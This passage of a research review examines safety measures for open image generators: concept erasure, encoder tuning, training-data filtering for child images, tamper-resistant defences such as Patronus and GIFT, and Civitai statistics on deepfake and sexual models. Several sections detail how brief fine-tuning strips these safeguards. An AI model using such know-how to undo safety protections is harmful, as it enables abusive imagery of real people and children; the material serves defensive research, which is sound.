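1. Set aside 100 of the offensive words for testing and use the other 337 for training.
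2. Have a language model suggest a similar but harmless substitute for each word. For "scumbag", it suggested "stuff bag".
3. Make a second copy of the text encoder. The frozen original reads the prompt with the harmless word, and the copy reads the same prompt with the offensive word. Training adjusts the copy until the two outputs point in nearly the same direction.
4. Put the tuned copy into the image generator. The image network now receives roughly the numbers for "stuff bag" when a user types "scumbag", and tries to write the harmless phrase.

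Training reduces the angle between E_new(offensive prompt) and E_old(harmless prompt), where E_old is the original encoder and E_new is the copy. The image network doesn't change.

Kumar and colleagues tested the result on Stable Diffusion 3 with the 100 words they had set aside. They used a program to read the text in each picture and scored how well its characters matched the requested word. The score fell from 93 to 69 out of 100 for offensive words, but it also fell from 90 to 60 for harmless ones. The number of character changes needed to turn the written text into the requested word rose by about 4.6 for both kinds.

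Only a third measure, which looks for the closest match within a longer text, shows the selective effect the researchers wanted. The distance rose by 2.05 for offensive words and 0.75 for harmless ones. They conclude that the method preserves harmless text, but by the first two measures, it degrades harmless text, such as a shop sign, about as much as slurs. All the prompts in ToxicBench request a particular word, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often offensive text appears when users haven't asked for it.

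Changing the encoder works better against harmful scenes. SafeCLIP is an encoder tuned to treat unsafe descriptions like safe ones. Friedrich and colleagues trained one generator with SafeCLIP and another with the ordinary version of the same encoder. They removed every flagged picture from the training data for both, but this filtering did not change the ordinary encoder. Over the full set of prompts, nine-tenths of them harmful, 9.6 percent of the output was unsafe with SafeCLIP and 14.7 percent without it.

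### What the tuning costs

Zhang and colleagues measured the side effects of tuning with two common scores. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of two collections of pictures, and here a lower score means less disturbance. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a CLIP score of 31.0 before tuning. MACE, a method for erasing many concepts at once, reduced it to 25.1 and had an FID of 36.5. TRCE, which also retrains the model to erase concepts, reduced it only to 30.5 and had an FID of 12.1.

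The researchers conclude that stronger protection generally reduces quality more. TRCE is a partial exception, since it was also the best method against explicit pornography, where 3 percent of requests still succeeded, compared with 19 percent for MACE. MACE was far stronger against violence, where 1 percent of requests succeeded, compared with 11 percent for TRCE. Two other methods broke the model completely when the team used them against copyrighted characters and political figures.

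Training-data filtering preserved image quality better. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss by FID, by the CLIP score or by a third score that predicts which pictures people prefer.

Average scores can hide a loss that affects one kind of request. When tuning affects a harmless prompt, a downloaded model ignores part of it or draws something else, rather than refusing as a chatbot might. Requests for swimmers, life drawings or medical illustrations are most at risk, because those subjects are closest to what the tuning suppressed. None of the scores above separates such requests from requests for pictures of buses and kitchens. The scores also don't show how often tuning distorts hands, faces or bodies, so we don't know how much of the loss affects users who make pictures of people.

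### After harmless customisation

Kim and colleagues next trained their tuned models on three sets of cartoons: Pokémon, with no humans; Naruto, an anime series with human characters; and drawings from Danbooru, an anime site, some of them suggestive. They checked all the pictures by hand to exclude exposed body parts, then gave the customised models the same harmless prompts as before. The table shows the percentage of resulting pictures in which the detector found exposed body parts.

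| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Before customisation | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 14 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| ESD, all weights | 1 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| ESD, stored in a LoRA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Training the fully tuned model on Naruto pictures removed nearly all of its protection. With the other sets of pictures, the customised model was less safe than the tuned original but clearly safer than an unprotected model customised in the same way.

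The effect was the same but larger with more explicit prompts. Over four sets of suggestive or openly sexual prompts, customisation raised the average nudity rate for the fully tuned ESD model from 11.5 to 27.4 percent. For SDD, a method that trains the model to treat a mention of nudity like an empty prompt, the rate rose from 4.3 to 24.8 percent. The untuned model's rate fell slightly, from 56.5 to 50.8 percent, so training on the cartoons had undone part of the suppression in the tuned models rather than taught them to draw nudity.

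In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues used human raters instead of a detector. They applied UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which recalculates the weights that connect words to picture content, and then trained the edited models on 1,220 Naruto pictures. The raters judged one picture for each of 50 unsafe I2P prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2. Retraining the whole model then raised it to 8, training with a LoRA raised it to 11, and training with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, raised it to 5. With FLUX.1, the number fell from 11 to 3 after the edit and rose to 7 after the training.

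These numbers are small, and only the rise from 2 to 11 is hard to attribute to chance. The safety checker also makes them harder to interpret, because it blacked out 7 of the edited Stable Diffusion model's 50 pictures but none after the whole model was retrained. The raters may therefore have seen unsafe pictures of a kind that the checker had previously hidden. Even so, the direction agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues, and because people judged these pictures, a quirk of one detector is less likely to explain both results.

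A similar difference appears among published models. In tests by Li and colleagues, SDXL produced safe images for 83 percent of the harmful prompts, while two faster versions, SDXL-Lightning and SDXL-Turbo, did so for 62 and 51 percent. The extra training that made them faster may have weakened whatever protected SDXL, but other differences between the versions could also explain the gap.

### The SPQR benchmark

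In *SPQR* (safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness), Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around harmless customisation. They applied eleven safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and some of these to newer models. They then customised each tuned model either with a LoRA, by retraining only the layers that connect words to the picture, or by retraining the whole image network. The training pictures showed everyday scenes with English captions, scenes with Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi captions, or specialist subjects such as art and medical scans. They used about 5,000 pictures for the everyday scenes and about 5,000 for each language.

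The robustness score is

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the increase in harmful output after customisation, measured with harmful prompts. After retraining of the whole network on everyday scenes, the scores ranged from 0.149 for a method called Forget-Me-Not to 0.980 for RECE, a refinement of UCE. UCE itself came second with 0.942.

The size of the underlying changes is unclear. Under the paper's safety formula, a score of 0.5 means no change. If Δ is in percentage points, as the formula implies, a score of 0.149 means that harmful output rose by only 1.7 points, which is too small a rise to call a "collapse", as the researchers do. At least one score also doesn't fit the formula. A method called SalUn scored 0.726, which would require harmful output to fall by almost a full percentage point, but it started at only 0.2 percent. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the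 scores, because it stayed nearly the same when the researchers changed how they combined the four parts of the benchmark.

LoRA training usually did less damage than retraining the whole network. The robustness score for a method called STEREO was 0.923 after LoRA training and 0.383 after full retraining. This helps ordinary users, most of whom can't afford full retraining. UCE was one of the exceptions, scoring 0.819 after LoRA training and 0.942 after full retraining. He and colleagues also found that their UCE-edited model produced more unsafe pictures after LoRA training than after full retraining. Captions in other languages did more damage to most methods than English captions. ESD's score fell from 0.684 with English captions to an average of 0.291 with captions in other languages.

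Picture quality improved after customisation for all eleven methods, and none of the models became worse at following prompts. A hobbyist or company that judged the new model by its ordinary output would see only an improvement and have no reason to check whether nudity had become more common.

### Why innocent pictures can bring nudity back

Safety tuning leaves most of the model's original knowledge in place and changes how the model uses it. Let W₀ be the original weights, S the change made by safety tuning, and F the change made by later customisation. The weights of the finished model are then

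W = W₀ + S + F

Customisation adjusts F to reduce the model's error on the new pictures. S made the original weights slightly worse at drawing ordinary things, so one quick way to reduce the error is to cancel part of S. This can restore the model's ability to draw nudity, and the training doesn't penalise that because the new pictures and captions contain none.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by storing S and F in separate LoRAs. When they subtracted F from the original model instead of adding it, the model drew less nudity, even with an explicit prompt. F had apparently learned something close to the opposite of S, although its training pictures showed only Pokémon.

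They also examined the model's pictures after every 200 training steps. Nudity returned early and the cartoon style appeared later, as one would expect if the weights first moved back towards W₀. In another test, they customised a tuned model with five photographs of sneakers. When they removed S and kept F, 62 percent of the pictures were harmful, compared with 32 percent when they had trained F without S from the start.

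He and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. Single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, so the units that represent Naruto's drawing style may also carry some information about nudity. Training that strengthens the style would then strengthen the nudity too. Their evidence is a series of pictures for one prompt, in which clothing disappeared at about the time the new style became obvious. Kim and colleagues' explanation has more support, because they changed the weights and saw the predicted result.

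The quality figures from Alam and colleagues partly support this explanation. The two least robust methods had considerably reduced the quality of the model's pictures, and customisation restored much of it. RECE had done little damage, so customisation had little to repair. But EraseDiff had done the most damage and was still fairly robust, so lost quality can't be the whole explanation.

### Proposed remedies

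Kim and colleagues propose a remedy based on their explanation, called Modular LoRA. The developer stores the safety tuning in a separate LoRA. Anyone who wants to customise the model removes that LoRA, trains a second one on the unprotected weights, and loads both together. The second LoRA is trained without the safety tuning, so it can't learn to cancel that tuning.

With the remedy, the rate on the harmless prompts after customisation was 1 percent each for Pokémon and Naruto and 4 percent for Danbooru, compared with 3, 3 and 8 percent for ordinary LoRA training. On the suggestive and sexual prompts, the average rate was 6.1 percent instead of 17.1 for ESD, and 1.8 percent instead of 29.1 for SDD. The remedy did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA training on I2P prompts after Naruto training, at 13 percent compared with 11. In a test of other harmful content, such as violence, 49 percent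 of pictures were still inappropriate with the remedy, largely because 41 percent were already inappropriate after safety tuning, before any customisation.

Modular LoRA suits a company that customises models on its own servers and can make sure it adds the safety file back afterwards. It is awkward for an open release, because the developer would have to publish the unprotected weights and the safety file separately, and anyone could leave the file out, as they can with a safety checker. Ordinary users who follow the instructions would keep their protection for longer, but people who want harmful images would no longer need any training to get them.

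Another option is to choose a safety method that survives customisation. RECE and UCE did this best in the benchmark by Alam and colleagues, but they aren't the strongest methods before customisation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 40 percent of requests for explicit pornography succeeded against RECE and 62 percent against UCE. That may be acceptable for a greeting-card maker, who mainly needs protection from accidents and would like it to survive a new drawing style, but less so for an app with a public text box.

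He and colleagues recommend applying the safety edit again after customisation. This should be fairly quick for a method like UCE, which calculates the new weights directly instead of training them. But a hobbyist won't think to do it without knowing that the protection has weakened. Hosting platforms and companies that offer customisation are better placed to reapply the edit, or at least to test each new model with a standard set of harmless prompts.

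### What prompt tests can't show about real users

A benchmark's designers choose its mix of prompts. Li and colleagues used about 300 prompts for each kind of harmful content, whereas real requests may concentrate heavily on one or two kinds. An app builder therefore can't predict the number of complaints from an average over such a set. An average over harmless prompts similarly hides differences between users.

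The tests also use different settings from ordinary users. Alam and colleagues fixed the sampling method and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, so that they could compare safety methods fairly. Real users change both. They also load several LoRAs at once, list things they don't want to see, and generate a picture again until they like it. The benchmarks in this section all start from text, so they don't cover a user who uploads a photograph and asks for a change of clothes. The customisation experiments don't cover recent small models such as FLUX 3 Image Klein, and most of them use versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022.

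Detector errors matter most when few pictures are harmful. Alam and colleagues compared their detectors with human judgements on 250 pictures and found that the detectors wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the safe ones. Everyday pictures are probably easier to classify, but at the same error rate, a model that never produced anything harmful would appear to fail on about one harmless prompt in ten. Human raters are more reliable when only about 1 percent of pictures are harmful, but they would have to look at thousands of pictures to measure an improvement.

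Finally, the benchmarks count a nude picture as a failure regardless of who asked for it. For people who want legal adult content, successful safety tuning is a defect, so they have a reason to switch to a community variant that removes the restriction. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports that such variants were especially likely to comply with sexual prompts. A benchmark result for the developer's own release is therefore a poor guide to the pictures these users get.

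## Laboratory tests: deliberate removal and attempts to resist it

No researcher has yet shown an open image generator whose safeguards hold against someone with the weights, suitable training pictures and plenty of time. Filtering the training data and tuning the finished model both create extra work for such a person, but in experiments that work takes only minutes. Newer defences are designed to make it take much longer. Their developers report some success, but outside tests of similar defences in language models have been less encouraging.

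### A filter for pictures of children

The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend that developers keep depictions of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content, because image models can combine subjects that never appeared together in their training data. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether removing images of children from training data works. They could not legally or ethically generate AI CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, with the glasses replacing sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. The experiment tests whether a model trained on many images of glasses but few of children can still combine the two.

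To build the filter, the team compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. Some estimated age from faces, some asked a vision-language model whether a picture showed a child, and some searched the caption for words such as "toddler". The best method combined a vision-language model with a list of 556 words. In a hand-labelled sample of pictures of people, it found 94 percent of those that showed children, but it also wrongly flagged 35 percent of those that didn't. With the same detection rate, it would miss more than 8 million pictures of children in a dataset of two billion images where 7 percent show children.

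Creţu and colleagues applied this filter to two public datasets: CC3M, with 2.3 million captioned pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face, with 34.3 million pictures that contain faces. The filter removed about 27 percent of each dataset, but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. In LAION-Face, it detected only 87 percent of the pictures of children.

The team then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. The models used the Stable Diffusion 1 design, and their training differed only in the filtering. They trained only the image network and kept an existing text encoder. Paid raters scored how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, and an attempt counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident.

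### What the filter prevented

Filtering made each attempt less likely to succeed, but it delayed an adversary only slightly. With prompts the researchers wrote by hand, an adversary needed 12 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success on the filtered CC3M model, and 9 on the filtered LAION-Face model. An automated search for better prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. Needing 12 attempts means that a little over one picture in five succeeded, and at five seconds per picture, 12 attempts take one minute.

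The filter had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Raters judged the average child to be about seven and a half in images from the unfiltered models and about 15 in images from the filtered models. After the researchers adjusted for style and quality, the gap was more than seven years with the handwritten prompts and about six and a half with the automated search.

The number 12 counts any picture that seems to show a person under 18. The security game that Creţu and colleagues devised lets the adversary require a particular age, but their counts of attempts don't include that requirement. If they did, the filtered models would have looked harder to misuse.

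Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children then cancelled nearly all of the protection. An adversary needed the same number of attempts on the filtered LAION-Face model as on the unfiltered one, and one more on the CC3M model. The children still looked 2.6 to 3.3 years older than those from the unfiltered models. The filter therefore delayed an adversary by about a minute of prompting under the loosest definition of success, and by roughly the 15 minutes of fine-tuning under a stricter one.

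The filter made no detectable difference when the team trained the models to depict a specific child. The team used three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected, so the models couldn't have already learned their faces. Raters were about as confident that a picture showed a child with glasses, and that it showed the right child, whether the model was filtered or unfiltered. For ethical reasons, the raters were five colleagues rather than paid workers. They judged ten pictures per child and model, a sample that could have missed a modest effect.

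To check whether the imperfect detector explained the weak results, Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect one. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character, Sprigatito, that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. Its name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped, but with a scrambled name and more extensive training the figure was 85.

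The experiment shows that a model can learn a completely missing subject and combine it with something familiar. Other missing subjects may be harder to learn. Stable Diffusion could already generate cats and cartoons, and probably other Pokémon, so Sprigatito was a small addition. A model trained without images of children, or of naked bodies, would have more to learn.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering protects closed models a little and gives open-weight models "no protection".

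### Playgrounds, women and mothers

A filter that removes children also removes much of what appears with them. Researchers gave the models three one-word prompts, "playground", "woman" and "mother", and had raters judge 50 pictures for each.

Filtering made it harder for the LAION-Face model to draw playgrounds but not for the CC3M model, probably because 58 percent of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so enough empty playgrounds remained. Neither filtered model had more trouble drawing women, but the LAION-Face model more often drew them in the style of a painting or other artwork. Both models drew mothers as older, although pictures of mothers were in some cases easier to get, perhaps because there were fewer children in the training pictures to confuse the model.

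A filter that removed fewer pictures by mistake solved some of these problems and created others. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked older and women no longer looked painted. On CC3M, it led to fewer playgrounds and more painted mothers. A standard score of overall image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer relying on it could easily miss these effects. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make the missing subjects easier to draw again, but not to correct the skew in how those subjects look.

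These faults are minor for a greeting-card maker, but they affect people who never wanted harmful images. The filter helps against people who seek such images only until someone fine-tunes the model.

### Small models and a stand-in

Commercial developers train on billions of pictures. Creţu and colleagues believe filtering would work less well at that scale, because more pictures of children would slip through and a better model would make better use of them. They point to the fall from 12 attempts on CC3M to 9 on the larger LAION-Face. Their view is plausible, but every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A large company could also pay people to check its data by hand, which would leave fewer pictures of children than any of the automatic detectors did.

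Using glasses as a stand-in raises a harder problem, because they are a small object on a face. Many of the test pictures showed no body, and any body that did appear was dressed. AI CSAM involves whole bodies and poses and may not show a face at all. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ for the two, and that the law prevents them from checking. Sexual content is probably harder to combine with children than glasses are, at least for small models. If so, the exact counts of attempts don't carry over, but it would be optimistic to assume that fine-tuning has no similar effect, since investigators already find fine-tuned models in offenders' possession.

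The study removed pictures of children and kept pictures of glasses, which corresponds to a model trained on adult pornography but not on children. Most developers of open image generators, including Stability AI and Alibaba, instead filtered out sexual pictures and kept pictures of children. Someone who misuses one of these models has to restore nudity, and legal adult pictures for that purpose are plentiful.

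*Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) provides some laboratory evidence on that kind of filter by comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the filtered version 2.1. Human evaluators looked at five pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any picture was unsafe. For sexual prompts from the I2P collection, the success rate fell only from 40 to 32 percent. For two sets of prompts that software had optimised to get past safeguards, it fell much further, from 47 to 15 percent and from 85 to 21 percent. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, and prompts optimised for one encoder may work less well on another, so the I2P result is probably the better guide to the effect of the filter itself.

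### Rehearsing the attack

Even harmless customisation can weaken ordinary safety tuning, and deliberate fine-tuning does so almost at once. Li, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on 200 captioned sexual pictures. ESD, the concept-erasure method, failed after about two training steps, and a method called SafeGen failed after about ten. Each step is a small adjustment of the weights based on a handful of pictures.

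The reason is that ordinary tuning only considers how the model behaves on the day of release. Let θ be the model's weights, H a measure of how well it produces harmful pictures, and B a measure of how much worse it has become at harmless ones. Ordinary tuning looks for weights that minimise

H(θ) + λ·B(θ)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Nothing in this formula prevents a slightly different set of weights from being very good at harmful pictures. Let A_k(θ) be the weights after an adversary has started from θ and trained for k steps on harmful pictures. A defence meant to survive fine-tuning tries instead to minimise

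H(A_k(θ)) + λ·B(θ)

The developer simulates an attack, measures how much harmful ability has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds of this, harmful training that starts from the adjusted weights makes slow progress.

Patronus works on this principle, with rehearsals that each last 20 steps and use random settings so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one kind of attack. Patronus also changes the decoder, the part that turns the finished grid of numbers into pixels, so that it produces a blank or corrupted picture when the grid represents something sexual. The decoder then acts as a safety checker inside the model's weights, where nobody can remove it by deleting a line of code. When attackers did no fine-tuning, between 1 and 3 percent of the adversarial prompts succeeded against Patronus, compared with 40 to 85 percent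 against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Kang, Park and Ahn found in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) that the length of the rehearsal may determine whether such a defence works at all. They studied the related problem of stopping others from editing people's photographs with AI. People can add an almost invisible pattern to their photographs before posting them, and a developer can support this by tuning a model to produce nonsense whenever a photograph contains the pattern. However, someone with the weights can train that behaviour away.

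Kang and colleagues first rehearsed attacks of three to five steps, but protection disappeared within one pass through the attacker's 73 pictures, just as it did with no rehearsal. They then simulated a longer attack once in each round of training and started the short rehearsals from where it ended. With this change, most of the protection remained after 20 passes. A second run kept noticeably less of it, and the attack changed only one part of the model, so the result is encouraging but not yet dependable.

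### Erasing the knowledge inside the model

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) took an approach that doesn't require the developer to guess the attack. They started from the idea that a model may stop drawing something but still carry the information needed to draw it. A picture passes through many layers of the network, and the output can't contain more information about the subject than the layers before it do. Tuning that only spoils the output may therefore leave the earlier layers intact, and fine-tuning can quickly reconnect them to the output.

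GIFT alternates between two kinds of training. One is ordinary training on harmless pictures, to keep the model useful. The other uses harmful pictures and minimises

−E + β·N

where E is the model's error on those pictures, N is the distance between the signals inside the network and random noise, and β sets how much weight the second part receives. Minimising this makes the error larger and turns the internal signals for the harmful subject into noise.

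The team tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and pornography. They compared it with ESD and with IMMA, an earlier defence that simulates attacks. When they fine-tuned each model on paintings in the style of Van Gogh, the ESD version could reproduce the style again by step 100. GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600, when the model began to reproduce the training pictures, but it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. The IMMA version produced only noise throughout, but IMMA also damaged the model's ability to generate and learn harmless content.

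The pattern was similar for pornography. The ESD version soon produced explicit content again, while the GIFT version kept producing noise or failed pictures but could still learn harmless subjects. Another 1,000 training steps on a harmless landscape prompt strengthened GIFT's protection, whereas harmless customisation had weakened ordinary safety tuning. Abdalla and colleagues cannot yet explain this result.

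### How long the protection lasts

The table shows what each defence withstood in its makers' own tests.

| Defence | Model protected | Hostile training withstood | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patronus | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Up to 500 steps and 2,000 pictures, then occasional failures | Picture quality almost unchanged; 1 percent of harmless prompts set off the defence |
| GIFT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2,500 steps with fewer than 40 pictures, the longest test shown | Close to the original, with possible losses for subjects that resemble the blocked one |
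| Long rehearsals against photo editing | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 20 passes through 73 pictures, the longest test | About three times the squared error when reproducing ordinary pictures |

Kamachee and colleagues cite resistance to "up to 2,500 steps" as a sign of progress. The figure comes from GIFT, whose makers show pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. Their test ended there, so GIFT might fail soon afterwards or last much longer. The attack also used only part of a set of 40 explicit pictures, because the defence had used the rest. After thousands of steps on so few pictures, a model mostly memorises them, and a more varied collection might have broken the defence sooner.

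For the same reason, the table doesn't show that GIFT is five times as strong as Patronus, which faced fewer steps but far more pictures. Li, Pang and colleagues estimate that defeating Patronus takes ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as defeating earlier methods, but those methods failed within 20 steps. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, 5,000 steps took 16 minutes. At that pace, 500 steps would take less than two minutes and 2,500 about eight. The hardware and the amount of work per step differ between the studies, but probably not by enough for these attacks to take weeks.

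Some tests also measure training error rather than the pictures a model produces. Li, Pang and colleagues varied the attack's settings and recorded how far this error fell, assuming that a high error means unusable output. When they attacked only the image network, some settings brought the error close to the original model's. The protection worked better for the decoder, where the error stayed well above the original's.

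Li, Pang and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims. In the first version of their paper, they wrote of protection against "white-box adversaries", meaning anyone who can see and change the weights. In the later journal version, they claim only better resistance to the fine-tuning attacks "evaluated in this work". Even in the first version, they conceded that no defence can stop someone with unlimited data and computing power, who could always train a new model.

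Defences tend to do best against attacks chosen by their makers. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reversed the leading methods for removing learned material from image models, along with a new method that resists the attack better. Casper and colleagues reviewed outside tests, mostly of language models. Makers of defences often report that a model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But the outside tests included methods designed to resist tampering, and those that lasted longest usually greatly reduced the model's general ability.

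Outside tests of GIFT and Patronus would be especially useful for two further reasons. First, both defences were applied to early versions of Stable Diffusion that had learned from pornography. A developer could instead apply them to a model trained on filtered data, which would have to learn the missing subject rather than recover it, and the combination might last longer than either safeguard alone. Second, the unprotected originals of these test models are already public, so the experiments don't measure real protection today. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their own defence can work only if the developer never releases an unprotected copy of the parts the defence changes.

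The drawbacks of these methods affect different people. Kang and colleagues note that their method makes pictures worse for every user, including those who never asked for protection. GIFT's tests checked that people could still customise the protected model with harmless pictures. The stated goals of Patronus don't include this, although customisation is one of the main reasons people choose open models. GIFT has so far blocked only one subject at a time, and it needs a representative set of harmful pictures. For AI CSAM, no ordinary developer may lawfully possess such a set.

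### A substantial barrier or none

Kamachee and colleagues write that removing sexual content from the training data "substantially increases barriers to misuse", because users must then teach the model what it lacks. Creţu and colleagues find "no protection" for open weights. The two groups hardly disagree about the facts, since Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always restore the missing ability, and cite Creţu and colleagues for it. Some researchers have also worked on both sides. Two of Creţu's co-authors worked on GIFT, and Stephen Casper is a lead author of both the paper that calls filtering a substantial barrier and the review that questions whether resistance to tampering can ever be a meaningful barrier.

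Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. If the test is whether an adversary eventually succeeds, filtering fails, and so does every other defence that has been tested against enough training. Creţu and colleagues have good reason to use this test for AI CSAM, because the people who want it are highly motivated and an image is no less harmful to a child if it takes a day to produce instead of a minute.

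Effective filtering makes misuse take more work. Instead of just downloading a model and typing a prompt, a person has to collect pictures, learn how to train a model and have a suitable computer. Kamachee and colleagues are thinking mainly of sexual images of adults and classmates, and of people who may give up when a tool doesn't work straight away. For such people, the 16 minutes of computing may be the smallest obstacle.

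Each side's wording goes somewhat beyond its evidence. "No protection" is too strong because an age gap remains and the fine-tuning itself is a small but real obstacle. "Substantially" rests on a study of language models and OpenAI's work on GLIDE, an early image generator, neither of which settles the question for nudity in image models. OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE on data with pictures of people filtered out, and then couldn't get that version to draw people. This shows that a very broad filter can stop ordinary prompting from producing the filtered content, though few would want to use the resulting model. It doesn't show how long the effect would survive fine-tuning.

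It is also harder to call filtering a barrier once people share fine-tuned versions of a model. Laboratory tests can't measure how many people would look for such a version or how many would give up.

Developers could at least test in the laboratory what a model produces after hostile fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues examined the public reports on ten popular families of open video models and found no mention of such a test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model of any kind, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss, whose developer had published such a test before release.

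## What community models and LoRAs are made for

Most models shared on public platforms draw fictional characters, artistic styles or legal adult content. On Civitai, the largest platform for image models, about 15 percent of models reproduced a real person before the site banned such models in May 2025. Those models had a smaller share of downloads and of the pictures users posted, and only a minority were openly sexual. Nobody knows how often people used the other real-person models to make sexual images, because that happens on private computers.

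### What most models draw

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected the public records of all 87,042 models on the site in December 2023, along with 2.7 million pictures that users had posted. About 90 percent of the models were LoRAs or similar small add-ons. They had ChatGPT sort the 500 most common tags into themes, then corrected the results by hand. A model could have several themes. Characters, fiction and entertainment covered 65 percent of models, artistic styles 35 percent, sexual content 17 percent, and scenery, objects and clothing 9 percent. A third of the people who had shared at least three models had made only fictional characters.

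A year later the site had more than twice as many models, on much the same subjects. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found the tag "character" on half of the models and "anime" on a third. Women were a far more common subject than men. Of the models tagged "woman", 21 percent were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1 percent of those tagged "man".

Wagner and Cetinic also list the 30 most downloaded add-ons. Judging by their names and tags, half were general tools, such as files that prevent malformed hands or add fine detail. Five were drawing or rendering styles, including line art and Chinese ink painting, and four were for women's faces or hair. The other six were openly sexual, and the name of one, with 363,000 downloads, refers to undressing people. None of the 30 was named after a real person.

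Most of the sexual models seem to have been made to depict invented people. Wei and colleagues classified 14,773 models as sexual in theme, and only 22 percent of these also had a tag such as "celebrity", "actress" or "streamer". Models with both made up 3.8 percent of all models on the site, although the sexual theme included tags as mild as "sexy".

### Models of real people

Civitai's records include a flag for models of real people. In December 2023, 13,516 models, or 15.5 percent, had this flag. By January 2025, the number had more than doubled to 33,804 of 221,304 add-ons, but the share was nearly the same at 15.3 percent.

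Hawkins and colleagues looked at a different marker, the tag "Celebrity", and found it on 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site launched, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Four-fifths of the tagged models were LoRAs. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous. More than 1,100 models were tagged for Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

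A small group of users uploaded a large share of the celebrity models. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one, while a single user had shared 975. The uploaders earned little on the site itself, where tips for all these models totaled about $1,500.

The tags give some idea of what the models were for. About 15 percent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 9 percent "pornstar", but only 0.1 percent were tagged "nsfw". Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Fourteen of the 100 depicted people who work in pornography. Most of the rest depicted actresses, musicians and internet personalities, and the model pages gave no sign that any of them had agreed to be depicted.

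### The same question on two platforms

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models. They searched for names containing "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" and dropped models with few downloads. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. They used each model's name and description to judge whether it was meant to produce a recognisable person, and only the name to judge whether it was meant for sexual content.

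On Civitai, 11 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 35 percent of the FLUX.1 variants were deepfake models. On Hugging Face, the figures were 0.28 percent and 14.5 percent. Across both platforms, 96 percent of the deepfake models depicted women.

The platform therefore mattered at least as much as the base model. Civitai is built around a community that shares pictures, while many variants on Hugging Face serve developers. Hugging Face also prohibited content published without the consent of the people it shows, and Civitai's rules had no such clause for models.

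Hawkins and colleagues see the release of FLUX.1 in August 2024 as a turning point, because it improved picture quality and was cheap to customise. New celebrity models became more frequent that month, and by December 44 percent of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were deepfakes. But the site-wide share of flagged models was still 15 percent in January 2025, so the Flux figure can't be typical of Civitai as a whole. The selection method may also have raised the Flux figure, because someone who makes models of the same actress for several base models has reason to put "Flux" in the title, whereas the maker of an anime style may not bother. The hand-labelled Civitai models amount to less than 5 percent of the add-ons that Wagner and Cetinic counted there.

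### Downloads and pictures

These totals count every model equally, whether it has no users or half a million downloads. Wei and colleagues also counted pictures, and found that models flagged as depicting real people were 15.5 percent of all models but accounted for only 5.5 percent of the posted pictures. The median such model had produced 7 pictures, compared with 16 for other models.

Real-person models averaged 582 downloads each, compared with 1,539 for other models, and received about 6.5 percent of all downloads. A likely explanation is that a model of one actress interests only people who want pictures of her, while a tool that improves hands is useful for pictures of anyone.

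Sexual models, those with Civitai's NSFW flag, made up 9 percent of models but about 24 percent of downloads, averaging 3,843 downloads each. They were used to make 9.5 percent of the posted pictures.

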